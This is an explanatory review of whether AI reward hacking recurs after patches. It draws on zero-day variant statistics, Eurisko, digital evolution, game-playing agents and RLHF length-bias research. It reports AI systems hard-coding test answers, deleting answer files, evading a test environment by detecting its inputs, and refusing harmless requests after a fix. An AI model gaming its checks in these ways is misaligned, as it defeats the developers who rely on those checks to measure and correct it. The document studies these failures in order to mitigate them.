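A root cause can be described at different levels, and experts can disagree about which to use. In 2014, a researcher reported that Freetype, a library for displaying fonts, could write past the end of its memory when loading an image because a calculation of the image's size overflowed. In 2020, attackers exploited a different mistake in the same function, which shortened the image's width and height from 32 bits to 16 before calculating the size. The 2014 patch had added a size check, but the check came after the shortening. Stone classifies the 2020 flaw as a variant, although someone who compared only the arithmetic mistakes could call it new. In another case, where a flaw in Chrome's Android code resembled an earlier one in the same component, she writes that one could argue the two are not variants.

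The comparison with AI training is limited because human attackers can study the patch itself. *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024* (Girnus, 2025) describes how attackers compare a program before and after a fix to see what the fix missed. Microsoft closed a way around SmartScreen, a Windows security feature, in November 2023, and by December a hacking group was using another. Microsoft issued a partial fix in February 2024 and a more thorough one in April. A training algorithm receives only scores, so it can't study a patch this way, although an agent that can read its environment's code might be able to.

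### Reopened bugs

Software teams also use a narrower measure, the number of reports they reopen when a fault returns after an engineer has marked it as fixed. This count requires no theory about root causes, but it mainly captures rediscovered faults. It also depends on how people file reports, since a team may file a new report instead of reopening the old one.

A count of reopened identifiers would miss the recurrence in the JScript case, because when the patch for the second flaw failed and the original attack still worked, Microsoft released the follow-up fix under a new public identifier. Separate identifiers can also make one flaw look like two. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024), in *We’re All in this Together*, conclude with high confidence that a 2023 flaw listed for Chrome and another listed for Apple's image software were the same bug.

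Regressions, in which a later change undoes a working fix, are the clearest examples of a bug that deserves reopening. In WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, developers fixed a flaw in 2013 and undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by 2022. A Windows flaw called PetitPotam returned in a similar way. Stone argues that better regression tests, which rerun old failures after each change, would have helped prevent cases like these. For an AI training environment, that would mean replaying each known exploit after every update, even those nobody has seen for months.

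### Categories that are too broad or too narrow

Project Zero's reviews also show how much the share of repeats depends on the standard. For 2020, Stone counted zero-days that matched particular flaws already public and found 6 of 24, or 25%. For 2021, in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) asked more broadly whether attackers were using new kinds of flaw, targets or techniques, and found only 2 novel cases among 58. She does not call the other 56 variants, but anyone who treated "not novel" as "the same failure" would put the repeat rate at 97%. Other accurate labels would give different rates. Of the same 58 flaws, 39 involved memory corruption, and 17 were use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

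Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) returned to matching particular flaws and found that 17 of the 41 zero-days from 2022 were variants of publicly known flaws. Only 8 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021, and Google's list attributes 2 of the 17 to regressed patches. The same matches therefore give a rate of 41% for any variant, 20% for variants of flaws already used in attacks, and 5% for regressions.

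The most recent review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. It does not report what share were variants, so these totals do not show whether repeats have become more or less common since 2022.

Even the totals have changed between reviews. Project Zero first counted 58 zero-days for 2021, which Google later revised to 69 and then 106. The last increase came when Google combined two teams' records, which also raised the 2022 total from 41 to 62. Assuming the longer list kept the original 41, the variant share for 2022 would fall to 27% if none of the 21 additions were variants and rise to 61% if all of them were.

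"Reward hacking" is the broadest useful category for AI failures, and under it any new exploit after a patch is a recurrence. If a developer instead defined a failure as "the agent deletes this test from this file," almost nothing would recur. Either definition can make a theory impossible to refute. A single unrelated loophole looks like evidence of continued optimization under the broad definition, while under the narrow one the record would show separate faults even if an agent found a new way to cheat every week.

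Broad categories also produce matches by chance. If unrelated exploits fell evenly into three categories, any two would match a third of the time. With 26 categories, the number of exploit types in EleutherAI's test bed, they would match about 4% of the time. Real exploits are less evenly spread. If 90% of them were hard-coding, two unrelated ones would match at least 81% of the time, so finding hard-coding before and after a patch would be weak evidence that the two events were connected.

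It is better to set the criterion before looking at the results, because afterward an analyst can nearly always find a description that makes two exploits look alike, or one that separates them, and may choose it without meaning to mislead. A developer who has just shipped a patch has a reason to prefer narrow categories, while a critic has a reason to prefer broad ones. It also helps if the person classifying the exploits doesn't know which ones came after the patch.

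A fixed criterion also makes changes over time easier to interpret. Google offers four possible reasons for the rise in the share of variants between 2020 and 2022: defenders became better at recognizing variants, they became better at detecting attacks that used variants, attackers used more variants, or vendors' fixes became less thorough. Only the last two would mean that the problem had grown. Reclassifying the older cases by the newer standard would remove the effect of better recognition, but it would not recover attacks that nobody detected at the time.

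### Sorting by cause or by appearance

Published taxonomies of reward hacks could supply the categories, but most sort exploits by what they look like. *ImpossibleBench* sorts by technique, and Lyu and colleagues sorted their 14 exploit patterns by the text of the model's answers. When they blocked one pattern and another took over, the second looked like a new failure judged by its wording but the same failure judged by its result.

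Gabor and colleagues sort exploits into three types. Hard-coding covers both writing the answers into the program and reading them from the test file as the program runs. The two look different, but both depend on the agent's access to the test cases, so this type is defined partly by cause. Modifying the testing procedure is defined mostly by appearance, though the researchers make an exception for agents that delete the tests after passing them. A heuristic solution works for many cases without solving the problem in general, for example by always returning 0 for large inputs. Gabor and colleagues call these solutions misaligned but not blatant reward hacking. Counting them would greatly raise Claude Code's rate of reward hacking, because it hard-coded answers on 2% of fair problems and wrote heuristic solutions on 21%.

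Their results also show a difference in cause that the three types don't capture. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, with tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the 145 fair ones. The code may look the same in both cases, but on some ambiguous problems an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. Repairing the tests might remove most of the hard-coding on those problems without changing the model.

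Dharna and colleagues come closer to sorting by cause. They separate cases where a system games its training signal from cases where it breaks the intended constraints of its environment. By this distinction, the hypothetical agent's hard-coding would be gaming the signal, while editing the tests and copying the fix would arguably both be breaking constraints, so the last exploit would be a return of the first. But this is only part of their scheme, which has five overlapping groups. Another of the groups collects failures of modern foundation models, whatever their cause.

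None of these four schemes sorts exploits by learned tendency, the property that matters most to the claim that a model is still pursuing the same result.

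## Early cases: Eurisko, digital evolution and game-playing agents

Researchers were telling stories about programs that got around a rule, and then around its repair, long before language models existed. One of the oldest is about Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that the program stored each concept as a record, with a number for the concept's worth. Its heuristics, the rules of thumb for choosing what to try next, were also records, so the program could revise them as it ran.

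In 1981 Lenat applied Eurisko to Traveller, a war game whose players design a fleet on a budget of one trillion credits and then fight with it. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the program started from 146 game concepts, such as acceleration and beam laser. It designed fleets, simulated battles between them, adjusted the designs and tried again. For example, when it found that ships could easily carry enough armor to stop energy guns, it lowered its worth rating for energy guns from 500 to 100.

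After about 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. The usual entry was about 20 lightly armored ships with one enormous gun each. In the first battle of the national tournament, the opponent sank 50 of Eurisko's ships and lost 19 of its own 20. Eurisko won the tournament easily. But according to *Hobby Pages* (2025), a gaming blog, the unnamed runner-up had also brought a large number of small, heavily armored ships. If so, a person had also noticed that the rules favored this kind of fleet.

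### What the rule changes did

Lenat described one rule change in detail in his articles on heuristics. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of battle, in ships that carried fuel. Eurisko used warships for this, so a moderately damaged front-line ship could trade places with a fresh one from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed the trade, but players had used it only in desperation, near the end of stalemates. The directors made the trade slower for 1982.

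Lenat wrote that the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the agility of the whole fleet. Both tricks limit the harm a damaged ship does to its fleet, so by that description the second is a displacement of the first. But Lenat did not say that the slower trade made self-sinking worthwhile, and the second trick may have depended on some other change.

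Eurisko won again in 1982, but there is less evidence about the winning fleet. *Hobby Pages*, a blog whose author could not find the list of ships, describes it as numerous like the first but fast and unarmored. Lenat, quoted in a 2009 article, remembered a fleet of small ships with powerful weapons, no defense and no mobility, which fits neither description. The blog also infers that the tournament moved up one technology level each year, so some of the difference between the two fleets may be due to new equipment rather than closed loopholes.

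The directors announced the final 1982 rules only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that this would have been too little time in the first year, but that Eurisko had since learned heuristics general enough to apply to the new rules. If he was right, practice under the old rules made the new ones easier to beat. Instead of changing the rules again, the directors then told him that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

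Lenat credited the 1981 win 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. He let the program run overnight, read the results in the morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes that would have wasted much of its time. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, and neither of them could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that even 40% may be too high, because Lenat wanted to promote his software, and argues that he used it mainly to run simulations. That motive is weak evidence that he inflated the figure, but the figure is only his own estimate. The case is better evidence that a person and a program searching together can get past a rule change than that a program can do so alone.

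Whether the fleets were failures is also debatable. They won battles within the published rules, which was the point of the game, and only the directors thought the result undesirable.

The rulebook defined the game, so a program that simulated the rules accurately was working on the real problem. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, pointed out that a program experimenting in a simulator can learn only about the world the simulator defines. Given a simulator of Newton's physics, it could never discover relativity. When a simulator stands in for something else, a program can exploit the simulator's errors.

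### Digital evolution

Digital evolution applies this kind of search to simulated creatures, robots and programs. An evolutionary algorithm copies a population of candidates with random changes, keeps those that score best, and repeats. The score usually comes from a formula called a fitness function, which serves as the proxy reward. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers in the field for stories, received 90, and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

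Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as well, and Krcah saw that they had large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air. The new formula removed the reward for standing still but still favored tall bodies, because a longer pole carries the foot higher. Toppling would have had no advantage over standing under the old formula, so the patch seems to have created the incentive for the second exploit.

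Charles Ofria's case went through more rounds of fixes. He was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. His system measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they detected those inputs.

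Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising, because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Likewise, one that performed it 90% of the time would pass once in ten tries, and the survivors would outbreed their neighbors. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast organisms replicated in the main environment and removing any that outpaced their ancestors.

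This is the clearest example of continued selection in the collection. Organisms that replicated faster left more descendants even though no fitness function rewarded speed, and Ofria could not switch that advantage off.

A similar fix worked in another experiment. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Randomizing the order solved the problem. The likeliest reason this worked when randomizing Ofria's inputs had not is that the networks could still earn a high score by learning as intended, whereas Ofria's organisms had no permitted way to do better.

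William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The best result put every atom at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model did not forbid. They corrected the model, but the next search produced a result that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The search kept finding low energies, as expected under continued selection, but a model with several missing constraints would produce the same two failures. A third round might have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

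Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software and scores them by the tests they pass. Asked to fix a sorting program, it returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and every candidate then received a perfect score. In a third, a limit on processor use led to programs that slept forever. Because these experiments were separate, the failures do not form a sequence. Lehman and colleagues say that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior "eventually" led to working repairs in all cases, but they do not say how many rounds that took.

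### Flawed rewards and loosely constrained environments

*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, presents 26 more recent anecdotes, mostly about reinforcement learning and language models. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved. The paper separates flawed rewards from poorly constrained environments. This distinction matters for repair because a flawed reward generally needs a new definition of success, while a poorly constrained environment needs bug fixes or explicit limits. Dharna and colleagues add that the boundary is fuzzy, and one of their best examples of recurrence needed both kinds of repair.

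In that example, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The world had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers walled in the area and penalized agents for leaving it. The hiders later found that they could push a ramp into a corner at a certain angle and force it out through the wall, which left the seekers with no ramp to climb. This loophole could not have existed before the fix, because the fix added the enclosing walls.

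The seekers also found an exploit. They climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. This helped the seekers, so it was not a new way for the hiders to win. In a contest like this, when one team improves, the other loses reward and has to find a new strategy, whether or not anyone has patched the environment.

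Agents trained on small battles in the game StarCraft II found two more exploits. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields regrow, and the agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. In the other exploit, the agents left the area where the training software controlled them, which returned their units to the game's competent built-in player. Dharna and colleagues present this as happening after the researchers had patched the shield exploit. But Jakob Foerster, whose account they print, places it in the first experiments, which did not use the extra rewards for damage. It is therefore unclear which exploit came first and whether this is a case of displacement. The results also differed, since farming shields earned points without winning, while leaving the area won battles without the agents fighting them.

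Some exploits appeared or disappeared without any patch. In one NetHack task, an agent has to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. An agent trained by Martin Klissarov and colleagues succeeded 40% of the time by staying on the top level, eating a monster that causes hallucinations and waiting until a nearby creature looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had missed this loophole, and the researchers suspect theirs found it by exploring more effectively. In Minecraft, an agent learned to earn the reward for crafting an item by making the item appear in its inventory without crafting it. A version that had first learned from videos of the opening minutes of human games did not do this, although the loophole was still open. The Minecraft researchers think this version had learned the normal way to craft well enough to avoid the exploit.

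Both collections also include repairs that worked.

| System | Exploit | Repair | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Sims's swimming and jumping creatures (Lehman and colleagues) | They used errors in the simulated physics to move impossibly fast or leap into the air. | Patches to the simulator | The creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. |
| Robots in the video game NERO (Lehman and colleagues) | They wiggled their way up vertical walls. | The developers closed the gap in the game engine. | The robots walked around the walls. |
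| Generator of programming puzzles (Dharna and colleagues) | It wrote comments claiming skills that its puzzles did not need, and a judge model believed them. | The judge saw only the code. | The judge based its labels on the code. |
| Controller for a fusion reactor (Dharna and colleagues) | It steadied the plasma with coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine. | The researchers removed those coils from its controls. | The retrained controller worked without the strain. |

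These repairs limited what the system could do or what its judge could see, or corrected the simulated physics, whereas Krcah replaced one imperfect measure of jumping with another. The cases here don't show that changing the environment works better than changing the score. Enclosing the hide-and-seek arena gave the hiders a new exploit, and a higher novelty threshold was enough to fix the Pokémon agent.

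### The boat and the limits of anecdotes

The most famous example of reward hacking is an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described it in 2016. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still averaged 20% more points than human players. This example doesn't show whether such failures return after a fix.

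Dharna and colleagues retell the story but report no repair or second training run. They ask whether the boat would have circled forever if the targets had been laid out differently or the course had no lagoon, and answer "Likely not." That is a reasonable guess about this exploit, but it leaves open whether the agent would then have raced properly or found another way to collect points.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a coauthor of *AI Finds A Way*, keeps a public list of specification gaming examples. Such a list can show what kinds of exploit exist, but an entry would be evidence about recurrence only if it also recorded what the designers changed, how much longer they trained the system, and what the system did next.

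Even accounts that include the fix usually lack a comparison run without it, so, as with the locked test file, nobody can tell whether the second exploit would have appeared anyway.

The stories in a collection are also a biased sample. A loophole that a designer closes before anything exploits it produces no anecdote, and a repair that works is less fun to tell about than one that fails. Suppose researchers make 1,000 repairs, of which 50 lead to a new exploit. If they submit half of these failures and 2% of the 950 successes, the collection receives 25 failures and 19 successes. The rate of displacement appears to be 57% in the collection, although the true rate is 5%.

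The bias can also lead to undercounting. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually treat these surprises as obstacles, fix the bugs and move on, and that most of the stories had spread only by word of mouth. A published experiment may describe only the final, working setup, even if it took five repairs. Nobody knows how many repairs went unreported, so the anecdotes cannot show whether displacement is common or rare.

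## Length and style exploits in models trained on human preferences

Chatbot training offers better evidence than these stories, because researchers can train one model with a fix and an otherwise identical one without it. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a policy then trains on the reward model's scores. An answer can earn a high score by being long, neatly formatted or confident in tone, whatever its content.

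### How comparisons become scores

A reward model assigns a number, r(x, y), to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning comparisons into ratings. The probability that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

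Preference comparisons record which answer people chose but not why, so very different scoring rules can fit them. Suppose people pick the longer of two answers 65% of the time because longer answers tend to explain more. A reward model that measured only length could match that rate by scoring the longer answer 0.62 higher. This shortcut works on ordinary answers, where length and explanation go together, but it stops working once a policy trains on the score, because the policy can add words without explaining more.

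In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal (2023) found that most of the increase in reward across three training settings came from longer answers. A reward that counted only length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brought over models trained on example answers alone, so either longer answers were more useful or the evaluations were also biased toward length. Singhal also tried a range of countermeasures and traced the reward's bias toward length mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the preference data.

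### Scores that keep rising while quality falls

Asking people to judge every answer in a training run is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models to imitate it, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked both scores. They measured optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The proxy score kept climbing as the divergence grew. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the gold score as rising with the square root of the divergence and then declining.

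Gao and colleagues fixed the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the preference data at 90,000 examples. The curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and the researchers could predict the peak gold score for each size. Later researchers found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

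None of these runs involves a patch, so a model whose quality drops some time after a fix may simply have reached the stage where quality ordinarily falls.

### Correcting for length

The most direct fix is a length penalty. Developers subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word), so an extra sentence raises the reward only if it adds more than the penalty removes.

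*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, a 2024 method that splits the reward model's output into a quality component and a length component, then discards the length component when training the policy. The length component is meant to capture everything the reward model learned about length.

DPO has no reward model to correct, but a DPO-trained policy implies a reward of its own, β log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)), where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. Length-regularized DPO changes the training objective to discourage long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that its ideal solution is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty per token from this implied reward. Length-regularized DPO is therefore the per-word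 penalty in another form, although real training may not reach that solution.

Other corrections change how people score the model rather than the model itself. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a language model to judge a system's answers against a baseline's, and its length-controlled version adjusts the win rate for differences in length. LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, has a "style control" option that adjusts its rankings for length and formatting. These adjustments give developers less reason to tune for long answers, but they do not change what a model learned from its reward. Lamparth and colleagues also note that the length-controlled win rate still shifts with length.

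### What moved when the penalty worked

Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a leading open reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four copies at each setting, then tested all 12 on new questions.

| Measure | Before training | No charge | Charge of 4 | Charge of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
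| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the models also became slightly more confident while getting far more of the trivia questions wrong. At the highest penalty, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 43 points, compared with 24 points without a penalty. Models trained without the penalty kept their initial confidence and accuracy, so RLHF alone did not cause the change.

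Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They suggest that hedging takes words and reward models score it lower anyway, so a policy pushed to be brief drops its hedges first. This is the strongest evidence of displacement in preference training, because only the patched runs changed. However, they did not test whether confident answers earned the trained policies more reward. If they did not, the penalty did damage but did not displace the exploit. The estimate of trivia accuracy under the strongest penalty is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

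A length penalty could plausibly also make models more likely to agree with users. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. In the training runs, however, the rate at which models abandoned an answer when a user pushed back did not change significantly.

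Miao and colleagues (2025) re-tested the kind of length penalty that Singhal had tried. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that models were too cautious and refused harmless requests. The team showed this with examples but did not measure refusals in models trained without the penalty, so the refusals may have occurred without it too.

### A fix can pass its own test

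Sometimes a bias survives a fix that appears to have removed it. Huang and colleagues (2025) published a correction that estimates how reward rises with length over a whole set of answers and subtracts that trend. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction appeared to work.

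But a policy gains reward by producing a better-scoring answer to the same prompt, not by outscoring answers to other prompts. Among 64 answers to each prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward rose slightly after the patch, from 0.103 to 0.116. On general prompts, the four newer reward models came to favor shorter answers, while on school math problems all five favored longer ones. The length problem can therefore return without a new exploit, because the patch left a length bias among answers to the same prompt.

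The same paper generalizes this point mathematically. Developers normally check a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but training may then push the policy toward answers unlike those in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting policies for which every such check gives identical results. After training, one policy has improved cleanly, one has improved but picked up a new bias, one has swapped the old bias for another without improving, and one has become worse. Developers could tell these outcomes apart by measuring the trained policies' own answers, but not by checking the fixed collection, even if they knew the true quality of every answer in it.

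The group surveyed 30 published methods for removing bias and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed one bias without increasing another. Five methods reduced quality in at least one setting. Another 12 improved the trained policy, but their published results did not show whether other biases had grown.

### Biases that were there before the fix

Finding a second bias after repairing the first does not show that the repair caused it. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, much of the same Stanford group, tested five finished reward models without training any policy on them.

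To test for length bias, researchers gave reward models correct and incorrect answers to school math problems, then padded the correct answers from about 171 words to 477. The oldest model picked padded correct answers over wrong ones at a high rate, even though it did no better than chance when the correct answers were of normal length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, more often chose the wrong answer over the padded correct one. The fix seems to have gone too far and created an exploitable bias against long answers, although the old and new models also differ in many other ways.

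When a correct answer began with a statement of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models otherwise got right, they sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Earlier researchers had already documented both biases. A developer who fixed the length bias and then noticed overconfident or flattering answers might be seeing a bias that the longer answers had hidden.

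Reward models can also be biased toward formatting and other style features. Wang and colleagues (2026), whose audit Lamparth and colleagues summarize, rewrote answers without changing their length and scored them with the reward model used in the length experiment. For 10 of 17 features, the reward model favored rewrites that a stronger language model judged to be worse. These features included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from an official. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks as a bias alongside length. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes pairs in which the worse answer has a more attractive length or uses Markdown headings, bold text and lists. These are all tests of finished reward models, so they show which biases a policy could exploit after a length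 fix, but not that any policy has done so.

Fein and colleagues also tried editing the reward model's internal activations. They found the direction that separated long answers from short ones and removed it before the model computed its score. This reduced the length bias, and the same method reduced the bias against hedging. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length repair. The method worked less well for agreement with users, because it also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

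### Several reward models, or several biases at once

Averaging several reward models might cancel the quirks that a policy exploits in any one of them. If each of five models had an independent 20% chance of overrating a bad answer, a majority would overrate it only about 6% of the time. But if all five learned from comparisons in which people favored longer answers, they will all overrate longer answers, and a majority vote will not help.

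Other researchers, using labels generated by a model, had reported that ensembles of reward models effectively reduce reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons, and also tested ensembles whose members were pretrained separately instead of differing only in the final stage of training. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, but several exploits got past them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a group of language models that evaluated solutions to math problems. The group's scores rose more smoothly than a single evaluator's, but with extended training they kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The policy appears to have found answers that all the judges scored highly, so adding judges did not prevent the failure.

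Recent methods try to correct several biases together, which should leave models fewer biases to exploit. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) penalizes a reward model for carrying information about length and agreement with the user. The version corrected only for length correlated least with length, but the version corrected for both scored best on RM-Bench and resisted flattery much better than an uncorrected model. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on seven superficial qualities, including length, assertiveness, sentiment and an air of authority, and on LMArena votes where style and preference conflict.

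These methods make displacement among the listed biases less likely. They cannot cover a bias that nobody has listed, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest that developers claim only "no substitution within the measured panel."

### Dynalize and the moving list of penalties

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to solve this by extending the list of penalties during training. Their method, Dynalize, trains the policy on a preference reward model while a second language model, the proposer, reads samples of the policy's answers and writes penalties for bad habits that seem to earn reward.

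Every five training steps, the proposer receives 32 recent rollouts, marked by whether they scored above or below average for their prompt. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring ones, and it must find a flaw in answers to at least two prompts. Another check discards any proposal that an existing penalty already covers, and at most one new penalty joins the list each time. A smaller language model, the judge, then checks every rollout against the whole list. The reward at training step t is

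r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ h_j(x, y),

where r_RM is the reward model's score, h_j is 1 if the answer shows the behavior in penalty j and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over the penalties active at that step. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5. On the Bradley-Terry scale, one penalty lowers an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to 38%, and four penalties lower it to 12%. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it.

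A Qwen model was trained on two tasks for 200 steps of 512 rollouts each. In clinical counseling, it wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model had been trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories. Separate benchmarks, scored by a language model, served as proxies for true quality. MindEval rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

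| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 | Average reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found. With penalties, the reward model's score ended lower and the benchmark score ended higher. The benchmark score still fell from its peak, by 0.12 in counseling and 1.6 in writing, compared with 0.32 and 4.1 without penalties. Dynalize also reached a higher peak on both tasks.

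The exploits were easy to recognize once someone looked. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt. About half of the decline in counseling quality came from the part of the MindEval score that rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. In one example, a patient said that irritation had "kinda" taken over, and the policy trained without penalties replied with about 200 words, including bold text and a bulleted list of things to try. The Dynalize policy answered in about 30 words, though it opened with "Got it" and asked two questions in a row, both close to habits on the penalty list.

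Repetition spread even to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In creative writing, the share of this reasoning that mentioned the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until a penalty covering it took effect, since the method can act on a habit only after it appears. The proposer kept adding penalties almost to the end of the run, 20 in all for counseling, which could make it look as if the policy was developing a new exploit each time the old one was closed.

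Most of the evidence suggests that the reward model had been encouraging many of the listed habits all along and that the penalties did not create them. Baldo and colleagues checked the policy trained without penalties against the finished list. More than 90% of its replies showed at least one of the behaviors, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. The procedure also finds new behaviors by design, because the proposer has to skip whatever is already on the list, so the list would grow even if the policy's habits never changed.

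Baldo and colleagues trained the policy on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, so that the reward model could see repeated openings. The longer conversations did not help by themselves, and without penalties quality again rose and then fell. The proposer found some of the same habits, such as stacked questions, and others, including numbered protocols and a ritual closing question. No penalty in any run concerned emojis.

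### Retraining the reward model on its own exploits

Dynalize produces a list of exploits and thousands of examples, which a developer could use to repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counseling. They chose answers that triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, and paired each with an answer to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They added these new comparisons, about 15,000 in all, to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

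The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When a policy was trained on it without penalties, reward hacking returned. The benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. Baldo and colleagues report that they then discovered 15 exploits, mostly different from the original 20, and conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits after developers correct specific biases.

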